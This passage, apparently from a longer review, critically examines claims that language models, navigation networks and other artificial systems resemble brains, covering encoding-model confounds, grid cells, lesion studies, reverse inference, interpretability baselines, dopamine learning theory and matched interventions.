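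The p-values for the order are extremely small, but their calculation assumes the 48 layers are independent. Each layer of a transformer adds to the output of the layer before, so neighbouring layers have similar activity and should predict the brain best at similar moments. Any gradual drift in timing will then produce a strong trend across the layers. Goldstein and colleagues also shuffled the layers 100,000 times, but shuffling removes the similarity between neighbouring layers along with the trend. This test gave p < 0.02 even in the middle superior temporal gyrus, where they saw no obvious order. The agreement across three brain areas and two language models is better evidence, as is an analysis that still found the effect after allowing for differences between electrodes and patients.

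The order might also arise simply because early layers mainly represent the previous word and late layers the current one. Late layers would then match later brain activity even if there were no similarity in how the network and the brain process a word. Goldstein and colleagues tested this by comparing the real layers with artificial ones that mixed the first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers showed a significantly stronger order. This is evidence against a steady shift across layers from one word to the next, but a less regular shift could still contribute, and a network that learns to predict the next word has to make some such shift.

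Even if the order is real, it links depth in the network to time within a single brain area. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a network that reuses the same layers over time might therefore model cortex better than a transformer does.

### How to divide the data

The scores in the 2021 study depended heavily on how the researchers chose the test data. They assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so the third sentence of a passage could be in the test set while the first, second and fourth were in the training set. fMRI signals drift slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so the response to the third sentence resembles the responses to its neighbours. If the network's activity is also similar for neighbouring sentences, an encoding model can use this resemblance to predict the response without capturing how the brain processes language.

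Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) tested how much this mattered in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* by building a model that contained no information about language. Each passage had its own set of features, which were similar for neighbouring sentences. With random splits, the model beat GPT-2 XL in both experiments of the reading dataset and accounted for 82 and 63 per cent of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained. In the story dataset, its R² was more than 100 times GPT-2 XL's.

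When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the model without language scored zero, as it must by design. GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero in the reading dataset. Its average R² over the language areas was about 0.03 in one experiment and 0.04 in the other, before correction for the noise ceiling. In the story dataset, Feghhi and colleagues could not predict any of the 60 brain regions significantly better than chance after correcting for the number of tests.

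The choice of split also changed which layers looked most brain-like. In the reading dataset, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored best with random splits, and the middle layers scored best with splits by passage. The correlation between the two patterns across layers was −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second, so changing the split almost reversed the ranking. Technical choices like this could also change comparisons of synergy by depth.

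Hadidi and colleagues repeated the tests on the same data with a larger set of models, and two conclusions of the 2021 study did not hold. Transformers that read only from left to right, as GPT-2 does, did not consistently beat either transformers that read in both directions or recurrent networks. All the language models still predicted brain activity better than static word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers wherever it appears.

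Samuel Nastase, a co-author of the Goldstein study, reviewed an earlier version of this work in *Open reviews* (Nastase, 2025). He agreed that random splits had undermined core results, including the link between how well models predict words and how well they predict brain activity. But he spot-checked other papers, including several he had co-written, and concluded that most published work had avoided the mistake. He also noted that other researchers had found the link with next-word prediction in much larger samples, including one with 100 people in fMRI and 95 in magnetoencephalography. The link may not have appeared in the three older datasets partly because they were small and used artificial texts. Hadidi and colleagues say in the published version that many studies avoid these mistakes.

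### Sentence length, word position and word meaning

A clean split removes the advantage from neighbouring sentences, but the remaining score can still come from simple, uninteresting features. Feghhi and colleagues tested this by fitting those features alone and then together with the language model. Suppose the language model explains 4 per cent of the variance, the simple features explain 3 per cent, and the two together explain 4.5 per cent. The language model then adds 1.5 percentage points to the simple features. That is 37.5 per cent of the 4 per cent it explains alone, so the simple features account for the other 62.5 per cent.

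By this measure, sentence length and position in the passage together accounted for 98 per cent of what the untrained GPT-2 XL explained in one reading experiment and 100 per cent in the other. A network with random weights can encode both. GPT-2 adds a fixed vector for each position to its input, so sentences in the same place in a passage produce similar activity. One of its internal functions also turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average more than zero. When researchers sum the activity over a sentence's words, this surplus grows with the number of words. So the success of untrained networks on these data does not suggest that the transformer architecture is brain-like.

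For the trained network, the researchers added features from simple to complex.

| Features | Share of trained GPT-2 XL's explained variance, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| + static word embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| + which sense of a word the text uses | 86% | 93% |
| + sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Most of the score therefore reflects which words a sentence contains, how many there are and where the sentence comes, and little of it depends on how the words combine. The structural features in the last row are a less simple explanation than the others, because the researchers derived them from GPT-2 XL itself. In the electrode data, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82 per cent of what the trained network explained.

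These shares do not prove that the brain responds to length or position itself, because two sets of features can predict the same part of a response and regression cannot determine which the brain uses. Earlier research on the electrode data linked the rise in activity over a sentence to people building up its meaning. Word position would predict that rise very well, because meaning accumulates with each word. The controls show that the scores are weak evidence for shared contextual processing, but they do not rule it out. Feghhi and colleagues also note that simple features might do relatively worse in datasets with many more hours of recording per person.

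Other controls have favoured the language models. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations between models and fMRI responses remain after reducing the number of dimensions, so they are not merely a result of the networks having many units. The correlations were also specific to models trained on human language, which rules out an explanation based on architecture alone. But any model trained on human language learns which words have related meanings, so the result is compatible with Feghhi and colleagues' finding that word meaning explains much of the score.

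### Depth in the network and place in the brain

The synergy comparison pairs the middle layers of a language model with association cortex, and the early and late layers with regions for sensation and movement. If this pairing reflected a shared order of processing, we might expect early layers to predict sensory regions best and deeper layers to predict association cortex best. Several encoding studies have reported a progression like this.

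Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, compared language models with brain activity in three languages. They used scans of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language for about an hour and a half. The main network was a 12-layer multilingual version of BERT. They divided the brain into 416 regions and tested each encoding model on a complete ten-minute run left out of its training, which avoids the problem with random splits.

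The network predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages. But most pairs of layers predicted activity about equally well in most regions. The best layer for each region did not follow a progression from sensory to association cortex, and the pattern differed between languages. Layers farther apart in the network differed more in their activity, so their similar prediction scores did not come from identical activity. GPT-2 also showed little difference in prediction between layers. Mistral, a larger model, showed clearer differences in some places but no simple progression.

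This result is compatible with that of Goldstein and colleagues, who found an order in time within single areas, because the scanner took one image every two seconds, far too slowly to detect shifts of a few hundred milliseconds. The result is evidence against a direct correspondence between a layer's depth and a region's place in the cortical hierarchy. Synergy could still follow a similar pattern in both systems without that correspondence. The middle layers and association cortex would then be alike in how their parts interact, but there would be less reason to think that they do the same job.

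Yang and colleagues also compared BERT with FastText, which provides static word embeddings. FastText predicted brain activity at least as well overall in all three languages. This differs from Hadidi and colleagues' result, perhaps because Yang and colleagues gave BERT only the current sentence as context, about 15 words on average. FastText and BERT also differ in training and vocabulary, so Yang and colleagues then compared BERT's input layer with its last layer. The last layer added information in 46 of the 416 regions and the input layer in none. Context therefore contributes information in a minority of regions, but those regions did not match the areas that researchers associate with contextual processing.

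All these effects are small. The highest average correlation for any large brain network was 0.038, in the default mode network. That correlation explains about 0.14 per cent of the variance, although some of the total variance is noise that no model could predict. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the story's grammar and plot are simple, so it may give an artificial network few chances to benefit from context.

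### A stricter standard

If a single score is weak evidence, researchers could require several kinds of evidence. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) proposes four tests. A network must predict brain responses better than all the controls do. Its relations to different brain regions must resemble the relations of those regions to one another. Removing a particular kind of information from the network must worsen its predictions of matching brain responses more than its predictions of other responses. Finally, the results must come close to the reliability of the brain recordings.

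Jia applied these tests to three existing sets of recordings and six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. None of the 146 combinations in the final analysis passed any of the four tests. Weaker standards would have given many positive results. For example, removing information from the network reduced accuracy in 2,710 of 4,320 comparisons, but either the losses were not specific enough or the network had already failed an earlier test.

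The study gives good reason to separate these claims, but only weak evidence that language models and brains differ. Only 35 of the 414 prediction results correlated positively with the brain, even before any comparison with controls. Other studies routinely find positive correlations, so something about this study's data, models or analysis made the basic effect hard to detect. The tests were therefore very unlikely to detect a more demanding kind of similarity, even if it existed.

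The first test also compares the network with the best of eight controls. If all nine were equally good, the network would come first by chance only one time in nine. Some controls, such as those that reverse the context or shuffle the word order, keep much of the language information. A network that loses to one of them may still predict brain activity from the meanings of individual words.

Jia treated one brain recording as the model and another as the target. These passed the test of relations between regions on all nine measures in one dataset, but on none in a second dataset, which compared different people. Jia did not run the prediction test or the test of removing information on the brain recordings. We cannot conclude that a network is unlike a brain because it fails these tests until one brain passes all four as a model of another.

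### Vision, and prediction in reverse

Researchers developed much of this method with vision, where image-recognition networks predict responses to photographs better than other models and sometimes come close to the noise ceiling. Bowers and colleagues have criticised the conclusion that these networks therefore see as people do. Features tend to occur together in ordinary photographs. Things shaped like cats usually have fur, for example, so a network that recognises cats by their fur could predict the activity of neurons that respond to their shape. To separate the two features, experimenters have to vary one while keeping the other constant, for example by showing a cat-shaped object with elephant skin. Even a large collection of natural photographs contains few such cases.

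Defenders of the networks accept that many current ones fail tests of this kind. Golan and colleagues reply that a failure refutes a particular network, not the practice of using networks as models, since researchers can change the architecture, the training or the images and test again. This is a reasonable research strategy if researchers count bad scores against a hypothesis as well as good scores for it, but Guest and Martin found that they seldom do.

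An encoding model also tests prediction in only one direction, from the network to the brain. Suppose half of a network's units carry exactly the information in a group of neurons, and the other half carry information the neurons lack. The network can predict every neuron perfectly, even though half of its units are unpredictable from the neurons. Muzellec, Kar and colleagues measured reverse predictivity, or how well neurons predict a network's units, in macaques. The networks explained about half the variance in the responses of visual cortex, but the neurons could not predict many of the networks' units. A network can therefore score highly in the usual direction even if much of its activity has no known counterpart in the brain.

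Some network units may lack counterparts among the recorded neurons only because electrodes sample a small fraction of the neurons in visual cortex. Neurons recorded in a second monkey are a useful benchmark because they are an equally incomplete sample. If the two monkeys' neurons predict each other equally well but networks and neurons do not, incomplete sampling cannot fully explain the difference.

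Language models that read descriptions of pictures can predict how the human visual cortex responds to the pictures themselves. Conwell and colleagues (2025) found that language models also predict visual responses in monkeys, which have no language. It is therefore more likely that descriptions and visual responses both depend on what is in the picture than that language shapes human vision. If one picture shows a dog on a beach and another a bus in a street, both the descriptions and the neural responses will differ. Two systems can thus match because they represent the same world, even if one takes in text and the other images.

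### Whether prediction is enough

Some researchers now skip the comparison with language or vision models and train large networks directly on recordings of neural activity. A strong argument for these neural foundation models is that, according to an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, they can partly generalise to new species, brain regions and tasks. This suggests that neural activity follows rules that a machine can learn, because a network that had only memorised the quirks of one set of recordings could not generalise this way.

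The main objection is that researchers may be unable to understand the rules such a network has learned, in which case they would have replaced one system they cannot explain with another. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) describes a similar, older argument about language models. Critics compare these models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which accurately predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles but did not explain why the planets moved. Some supporters answer that language may be too complex for a simple theory, so the most accurate model is the best theory available, even if it is hard to interpret.

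Suzuki and Sugawara argue that both sides ask for too much or too little. A language model can show that something is possible even if it works quite differently from a person. If it learns a grammatical pattern without built-in rules, such rules are not strictly necessary to learn it. To explain how people do it, a model would have to take the same kind of input as people and broadly predict their behaviour, and its internal steps would have to correspond to those of the brain at some suitable level of detail. They conclude that current language models do not meet these requirements.

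An accurate foundation model of the brain could be very useful, because researchers can run experiments on it that would be impossible on a person. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* recommends treating pretrained AI models as systems to perturb and modify in this way, though nobody built them to explain the brain. But a brain model's accuracy alone would not reveal the mechanism, for the same reason that matching synergy does not.

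## Earlier comparisons that claimed too much

Several well-known claims about brains and machines weakened when other researchers changed the settings or ran the same analysis on a system they already understood.

### Grid cells in networks that navigate

A rat's medial entorhinal cortex, an area next to the hippocampus, contains neurons called grid cells. As the rat explores a box, each grid cell fires at places that form a hexagonal lattice. Each animal has a handful of modules, which are groups of grid cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. Spacing differs between modules. Most neuroscientists think grid cells support path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room.

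In 2018 Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* that grid-like patterns emerged in an artificial network trained to path integrate. Other groups reported similar results. In 2023 Sorscher, Mel and colleagues stated in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that recurrent networks develop hexagonal grid cells if they learn this task and their activity cannot be negative. If the task alone produced the pattern, the pattern in rats would be evidence of what the circuit evolved to do.

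In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often networks trained to navigate develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, the training method and how the network had to report its position. A network passed the navigation test if its error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal firing. Most networks learned to navigate, but few had such a unit. The search concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before, so a neutral search would probably have found fewer.

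The form of the report mattered most. Networks that had to output coordinates did not develop grids. Neither did networks whose output units each had to respond in a simple bell-shaped bump around one place, roughly as place cells in the hippocampus do. Grids appeared when the modellers surrounded each bump with a ring of inhibition, using targets similar to

f(d) = α_E exp(−d² / 2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−d² / 2σ_I²)

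where d is the distance from the unit's preferred place and σ_I is larger than σ_E. The formula subtracts a wide bump from a narrow one. A wide bump consists mostly of slow variation across space, so subtracting it leaves variation concentrated around one spatial scale. A network that has to reproduce such targets needs units that vary at that scale, and a hexagonal lattice is a good way to do this when activity cannot be negative. By choosing the width of the target, the modellers also chose the spacing of the grid. Nearly all the networks had only one module.

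Even these targets often failed to produce grids. The code behind several earlier papers used a closely related formula, a difference of softmaxes, which the papers did not mention. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the published formula, they found no grids. They then ran 1,086 networks within the range where the theory allowed grids, and only one scored better than the networks trained on the softmax version. Two other runs with that network's settings but different random seeds scored poorly. Real place cells respond over areas of different sizes, and often at several places. When the researchers gave the output units this variety, the networks still tracked position accurately, but the grids disappeared.

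In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied that these results agreed with their theory of when grids should and should not appear. They said that nearly every network develops hexagonal grids once the theory's conditions are met, and they defended the targets as biologically plausible.

The two sides therefore agree about much of the data and disagree mainly about what the theory explains. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, argued that the theory is about the targets and not about navigation. They cited an earlier result from Sorscher's own group, in which networks with no movement signal developed grids when trained on the same targets. They also noted that the reply had shown robustness only for target widths of 11 to 13 centimetres.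 Between 8 and 20 centimetres, small changes in width could make the grids vanish, even in networks as large as those in the reply.

Navigation may still contribute. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, reviewed models that only encode position and found that their lattices fall into two orientations 30 degrees apart, which animals do not show. Adding path integration aligns the lattices. They conclude that a model reproduces several modules at once only if it combines path integration, a position code that other cells read out nonlinearly, and biological limits such as low, non-negative activity. Both have worked on such models, so they are not neutral, but their conclusion is more specific than the original claim and easier to test.

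The link between grid cells and path integration in animals also still holds, because it doesn't depend on trained networks. Dorrell and Whittington describe an experiment in which researchers removed one type of receptor from the region. This disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and it impaired the animals' path integration. Connections between entorhinal cells also match those that a hand-designed model needs to shift its activity as the animal moves.

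A peer review that *eLife* published with *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* points out that a network can help to test what a circuit is for if modellers already know the biological constraints, or help to find the constraints if they already know what the circuit is for. A modeller who adjusts the constraints until grids appear cannot also count the grids as evidence for the function.

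### A chip whose design is known

The grid-cell dispute is hard to settle because nobody has a complete description of the rat's brain to check the models against. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, a processor in early home computers. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and enthusiasts had reconstructed it from microscope images so accurately that a simulation could run the original software. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

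"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports disabling a chip's transistors one at a time and checking whether it could still start each of three video games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these were necessary for only one game, so by the usual reasoning of lesion studies there might be a "Donkey Kong transistor".

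No part of the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong. Each transistor belongs to a general-purpose circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits. If, while starting up, only Donkey Kong adds two numbers that produce a carry from a certain digit, damaging a transistor in the circuit that handles that carry will stop only Donkey Kong. The game needs that transistor to carry a digit, and a fourth game might need it just as much.

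Other methods also gave results that looked informative. Jonas and Kording used Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of another signal, on the average activity of five parts of the chip. It correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers briefly, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall, and it indicated communication between two independent parts of the instruction decoder when the chip ran Donkey Kong. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel, but of those the researchers examined, none controlled it directly.

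A model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting the joint activity of 64 of them, even though most pairs were only weakly correlated. Looking only at pairs would have wrongly suggested that the transistors acted independently, and the pairwise synergy studies share this limitation.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors, since neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors, and can sometimes take over from damaged neighbours. They also concede that their games were poor experiments because starting a game involves many operations at once, and that the lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single operation. These are reasonable objections to generalising from the chip, but most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand than a brain.

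Lesions are more informative when the damaged part matches the function being tested. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a thought experiment from 2014, describes a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that all the ones with display problems have damaged video cards and correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still does not know how the card works. The mathematics test that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave to damaged language models resembles the video games more than the display, because solving a problem requires many different operations.

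### Reading a mental process off an active region

Brain-imaging researchers often reason in the opposite direction from a lesion study. They see activity in a region and infer that the person was engaged in a process associated with it. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack called this reverse inference and showed that its strength depends on how selectively the region responds. By Bayes' theorem,

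P(process | active) = P(active | process) P(process) / [P(active | process) P(process) + P(active | no process) P(no process)]

Earlier studies in which a process activated the region provide evidence only about P(active | process). Researchers who cite them also need to know how often the region is active without the process.

Poldrack found that activity in Broca's area was weak evidence that a task involved language, even though neurologists have linked the area to language since the nineteenth century. Across 3,222 comparisons in a database of imaging studies, the area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19 per cent) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8 per cent). Someone who gave even odds that a task involved language should therefore raise the probability to about 69 per cent after seeing the area active. If they started instead from the proportion of language tasks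 in the database, 27 per cent, the probability would rise to only 45 per cent.

Activity in a less selective region is even weaker evidence. In 2011 an opinion article in *The New York Times* claimed that people literally love their iPhones, because the sight or sound of one activated the insula, which the author associated with love and compassion. Poldrack and more than forty other neuroscientists replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies. If love always activated the insula and a third of other states did too, seeing it active would raise a 10 per cent probability of love to only 25 per cent.

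Defenders of reverse inference point out that the task in a particular experiment limits which mental processes could explain a region's activity. Florian Hutzler argued in 2014 that researchers should calculate the probabilities for the task in question, because a region that responds to many processes across all experiments may respond to only one of those the task could involve. Activity patterns across the whole brain also carry more information than activity in a single region. In 2009 Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson trained a classifier that could identify, with about 80 per cent accuracy, which of eight tasks a person was doing, even for people whose scans were not in its training data. But the classifier could choose only among those eight tasks.

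Concluding that a language model's middle layers integrate information because their synergy is high is also a reverse inference. To judge it, we would still need to know how often synergy is high where nothing is integrated, which can happen under MMI.

### A dead salmon and random networks

Reverse inference assumes that the region was active, which can be wrong. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found 16 active voxels, several of them grouped in the salmon's brain.

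The analysis tested 8,064 voxels, each with a threshold of p < 0.001. Even with no real activity, about eight should pass by chance. Neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives can also form a cluster that looks like real activity. The simplest correction, dividing a threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, would require p < 0.000006 for each voxel. When Bennett and colleagues used standard corrections, no active voxels remained.

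Lieberman and Cunningham objected to this remedy in the same year, arguing that strict thresholds make researchers miss real effects and that repeated studies would eventually expose false ones. Their point about missed effects is fair, but repetition only helps if other researchers publish their failures. Correction did not always control false positives, either. In 2016 Eklund and colleagues analysed resting scans of healthy people as if the people had been doing a task. Some common methods that were supposed to give false positives in 5 per cent of group analyses gave them in up to 70 per cent.

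*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar failures in research on how artificial networks work. Its counterpart to the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In one demonstration, the researchers gave 300 film-review sentences to a BERT model with random weights and correlated its activity with whether each review was positive. Many correlations passed p < 0.05 because, as in the salmon study, the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests.

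A correction removes those results, but it does not help with probes, small classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activity. Researchers often conclude that a network represents a property if a probe does better than guessing. The 2025 paper compared trained networks with 100 randomised versions as well as with simple guessing:

| What the probe predicted | Network | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
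|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a review was positive | BERT | Every layer was clearly better | No layer was distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Accuracy was highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers were better, by much less |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Even the input to the first layer did much better (R² about 0.45) | The final layers were better |

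Probes can succeed on random networks because the input already contains much of the answer. "Awful" and "excellent" enter the network as different numbers, and random layers usually keep them different. Probes were especially likely to succeed in the place-name test because the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained word embeddings. R² was still about 0.38 after the last random layer. A probe's success therefore shows that the information is available, but not that the network computed it.

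Other methods have failed in similar ways. Earlier studies found that maps of which parts of an image influenced a network's decision could still look sensible after the network's weights had been randomised. Sparse autoencoders, which are used to find interpretable features in a network's activity, produced apparently meaningful features from random transformers. Methods for finding the circuit behind a behaviour have also produced explanations in random networks.

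Switching parts off can also leave more than one explanation. Suppose two units both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit leaves the output unchanged, because the other is sufficient. One researcher could conclude that the first unit explains the behaviour, and another that the second does, and both explanations would reproduce the output perfectly. Forcing either unit to 1 when the input is 0 would change the output to 1, showing that both units can affect it. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

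*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers the objection that these faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. It answers that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's complexity, amount to statistical controls. It also accepts that exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses rather than testing them, need not meet the same standard.

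The synergistic core passed one test of this kind, since Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did not find it in models with random weights. The paper's other suggested controls include randomising one block of a network at a time, which could show which layers the pattern depends on. Another is to rotate the activity vectors at random, but this would not work for this measure if applied to each head separately, because rotation does not change a vector's length.

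### Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

One comparison between an algorithm and the brain has done much better. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s, learns to predict future reward by comparing successive predictions. At each moment it calculates an error,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward received, V(s) is the reward predicted from situation s, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. A positive error raises the earlier prediction and a negative error lowers it.

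Suppose an animal has learned that a light, which comes on at random times, always leads to one unit of juice, and suppose γ is 1. When the light comes on, the prediction jumps from about 0 to 1, so the error is +1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. Before learning, the only error is +1, when the juice arrives.

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this. They fire in a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly, respond to the cue instead after learning, and pause when expected juice is missing. Schultz had recorded some of these responses before anyone compared them with the algorithm, so the algorithm did not predict all of them in advance. But the theory specified the direction, timing and relative size of the responses,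 which made later tests possible.

One test used blocking, in which a second cue appears alongside one that already predicts a reward perfectly. The prediction error is then zero, so an animal should learn little about the second cue. In 2001 Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz confirmed that monkeys learned little about the second cue and that their dopamine neurons hardly responded to it, although it had been paired with juice as often as a control cue. In 2005 Bayer and Glimcher found that the firing rates of dopamine neurons followed the size of the calculated error when it was positive, but less well when it was negative.

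In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking procedure in rats, but used light to activate dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, supplying the missing error signal. These rats learned about the second cue, while rats given the same stimulation at other times did not. Because the theory specified the signal's timing and effect, the experimenters knew when to change it and could predict what the rats would learn. No one had tested the overstated claims about grid cells, transistors or active regions in this way.

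Recent experiments have challenged the theory. Jeong and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2022 that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what might have caused it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In one test, mice received sugar water at unpredictable times. Their dopamine response to it grew with experience, whereas a standard TD model predicts no change or a decrease. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman proposed in 2023 that dopamine controls how fast animals learn from their actions and does not carry the error itself.

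Qian and colleagues answered the first challenge in 2025 with a TD model that also represents the time between trials. Their model accounted for how dopamine and behaviour changed when rewards also arrived without a cue, while the backward-looking model did not. But TD learning does not specify how an animal divides its experience into situations, so defenders can sometimes rescue the theory by choosing a different division. The causal experiments are very strong evidence that dopamine drives learning, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because rival theories also give dopamine a role in learning.

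### Checks for a new comparison

The weaker cases suggest questions to ask of any new claim that a brain and an artificial system work alike:

- **Did the modeller's choices produce the resemblance?** Researchers should vary the choices that the claim treats as unimportant and report how many runs succeed.
- **Does the analysis find the same thing where it should find nothing?** A network with random weights is one such case.
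- **Does the method recover a design that is already known?** Researchers could build a network that combines its inputs only at a chosen depth, then check whether synergy peaks there.
- **How often does the feature occur without the process?** Researchers should estimate this rate as well as the rate with the process.
- **Does the task isolate the function?** If a task uses many operations, damage can show that a part is necessary without revealing what the part does.
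- **Could the prediction have failed?** It should give the direction, place and approximate size of an effect before anyone looks, and researchers should count a miss against the theory before they adjust the model.

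## Testing brains and models with matched interventions

Researchers have tested synergy differently in language models and in brains. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off high-synergy heads in language models and measured the change in behaviour. In the brain studies, an anaesthetic or a severe injury changed a person's whole state, and researchers measured how far the brain's integration of information fell. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treat the results as equivalent. They report that high-synergy units matter most to a model's performance and add that "the same is true in the human brain", because high-synergy regions are the most vulnerable when people lose consciousness.

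In the models, the researchers chose which parts to damage and measured the effect on behaviour. In people, the intervention was an anaesthetic, which acts on the whole brain, and the outcome was a statistic computed from brain activity. A fall in synergy under anaesthesia therefore does not show what people would be unable to do if they lost only their high-synergy regions.

High-synergy regions could also show the largest losses simply because they start with higher values. If a drug lowered every region's synergy by a tenth, a region that started at 50 would lose 5, while one that started at 10 would lose 1.

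The researchers compared patients with brain injuries to healthy volunteers, which does not match the test in the models. A matching test would compare patients whose injuries lie in high-synergy regions with patients who have equally large injuries elsewhere, and measure what each group can still do. Researchers could also run a counterpart of anaesthesia on a language model by adding noise to all its weights until its replies stop making sense, then checking where synergy falls most.

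### Driving brain activity with chosen inputs

The least invasive way to intervene in a brain is to choose what it sees or reads. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used an artificial network to design images that would control firing at recording sites in macaque V4, an area midway along the brain's visual pathway. In one test, they tried to push a single site's firing above its highest natural rate. In the other, they tried to make one site in a group of 5 to 40 fire strongly while the others stayed quiet. The images predictably pushed sites beyond their natural range. Control over groups was imperfect, though better than any achieved before.

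In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) fitted a GPT-based encoding model to fMRI responses from five people who had each read 1,000 sentences. They then used the model to choose new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses in the brain's language areas. According to EL Gazette, a publication for English-language teachers, they chose two sets of 250 sentences from a collection of 1.8 million. The sentences produced the predicted responses in people whose data had not been used to fit the model.

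In both experiments, researchers used the artificial network as a tool for perturbing the brain. The monkey experiment used natural images as the comparison, and the human experiment compared sentences chosen to drive activity with sentences chosen to suppress it. These tests are harder than predicting held-out responses because the network has to predict responses to inputs selected for their extreme effects. Features that usually occur together may also occur separately in such inputs.

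The results still support only the claim that brains and models share a sensitivity to certain inputs. The experiments measured brain activity, not what the monkeys saw or what the people understood. A sentence that suppresses activity in the language network leaves the network intact, so presenting one is not equivalent to switching off a model's attention heads. Tuckute and colleagues found that the strength of a response depended largely on how unexpected the words were and how well formed the sentence was. Another system that estimated these two properties well might choose equally effective sentences, even if its internal workings were different.

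### Damaging units that a brain-imaging task selects

Neuroscientists often find a person's language network by comparing brain responses to sentences with responses to strings of invented words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave the same kind of test to language models. They used 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, each 12 words long, and selected the units (individual numbers in a layer's output) whose activity differed most between the two sets. One of the Llama models has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, so the most selective 1 per cent is about 1,300 units.

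Damage to these units severely disrupted language in all ten models tested this way. After losing 1 per cent of its units, one model continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". After losing as many random units, it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog". Removing even 0.125 per cent of the units substantially lowered scores on three language benchmarks (Cohen's d 0.8, against 0.1 for random units).

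The matching human evidence comes from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People whose damage is confined to the language areas have serious difficulty with language but largely keep their abilities in arithmetic, general reasoning and understanding other people's thoughts. Damage to brains and to models therefore shows that both contain parts that language depends on. This reasonably supports a shared functional role, at a coarse level.

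However, AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that damage to the models does not spare reasoning the way brain damage can. A model that cannot process sentences cannot do any task presented in words, while a person with aphasia can still work on a sum written in digits or respond to a picture. The researchers also found units specialised in difficult reasoning in only three of ten models, and units specialised in social inference in only four.

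Random units are a weak control because they may differ from the selected ones in position and activity. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, added a group of units with the lowest activity. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. On the MATH benchmark, damaging the least active units hurt performance significantly more than damaging the most active or random ones. Units selected with arithmetic problems also mattered more for social reasoning than units selected with stories about false beliefs. A brain-imaging task can therefore identify units that respond to a kind of problem without identifying those the model uses to solve it, and a synergy ranking could have the same limitation.

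### Damage within and across kinds of task

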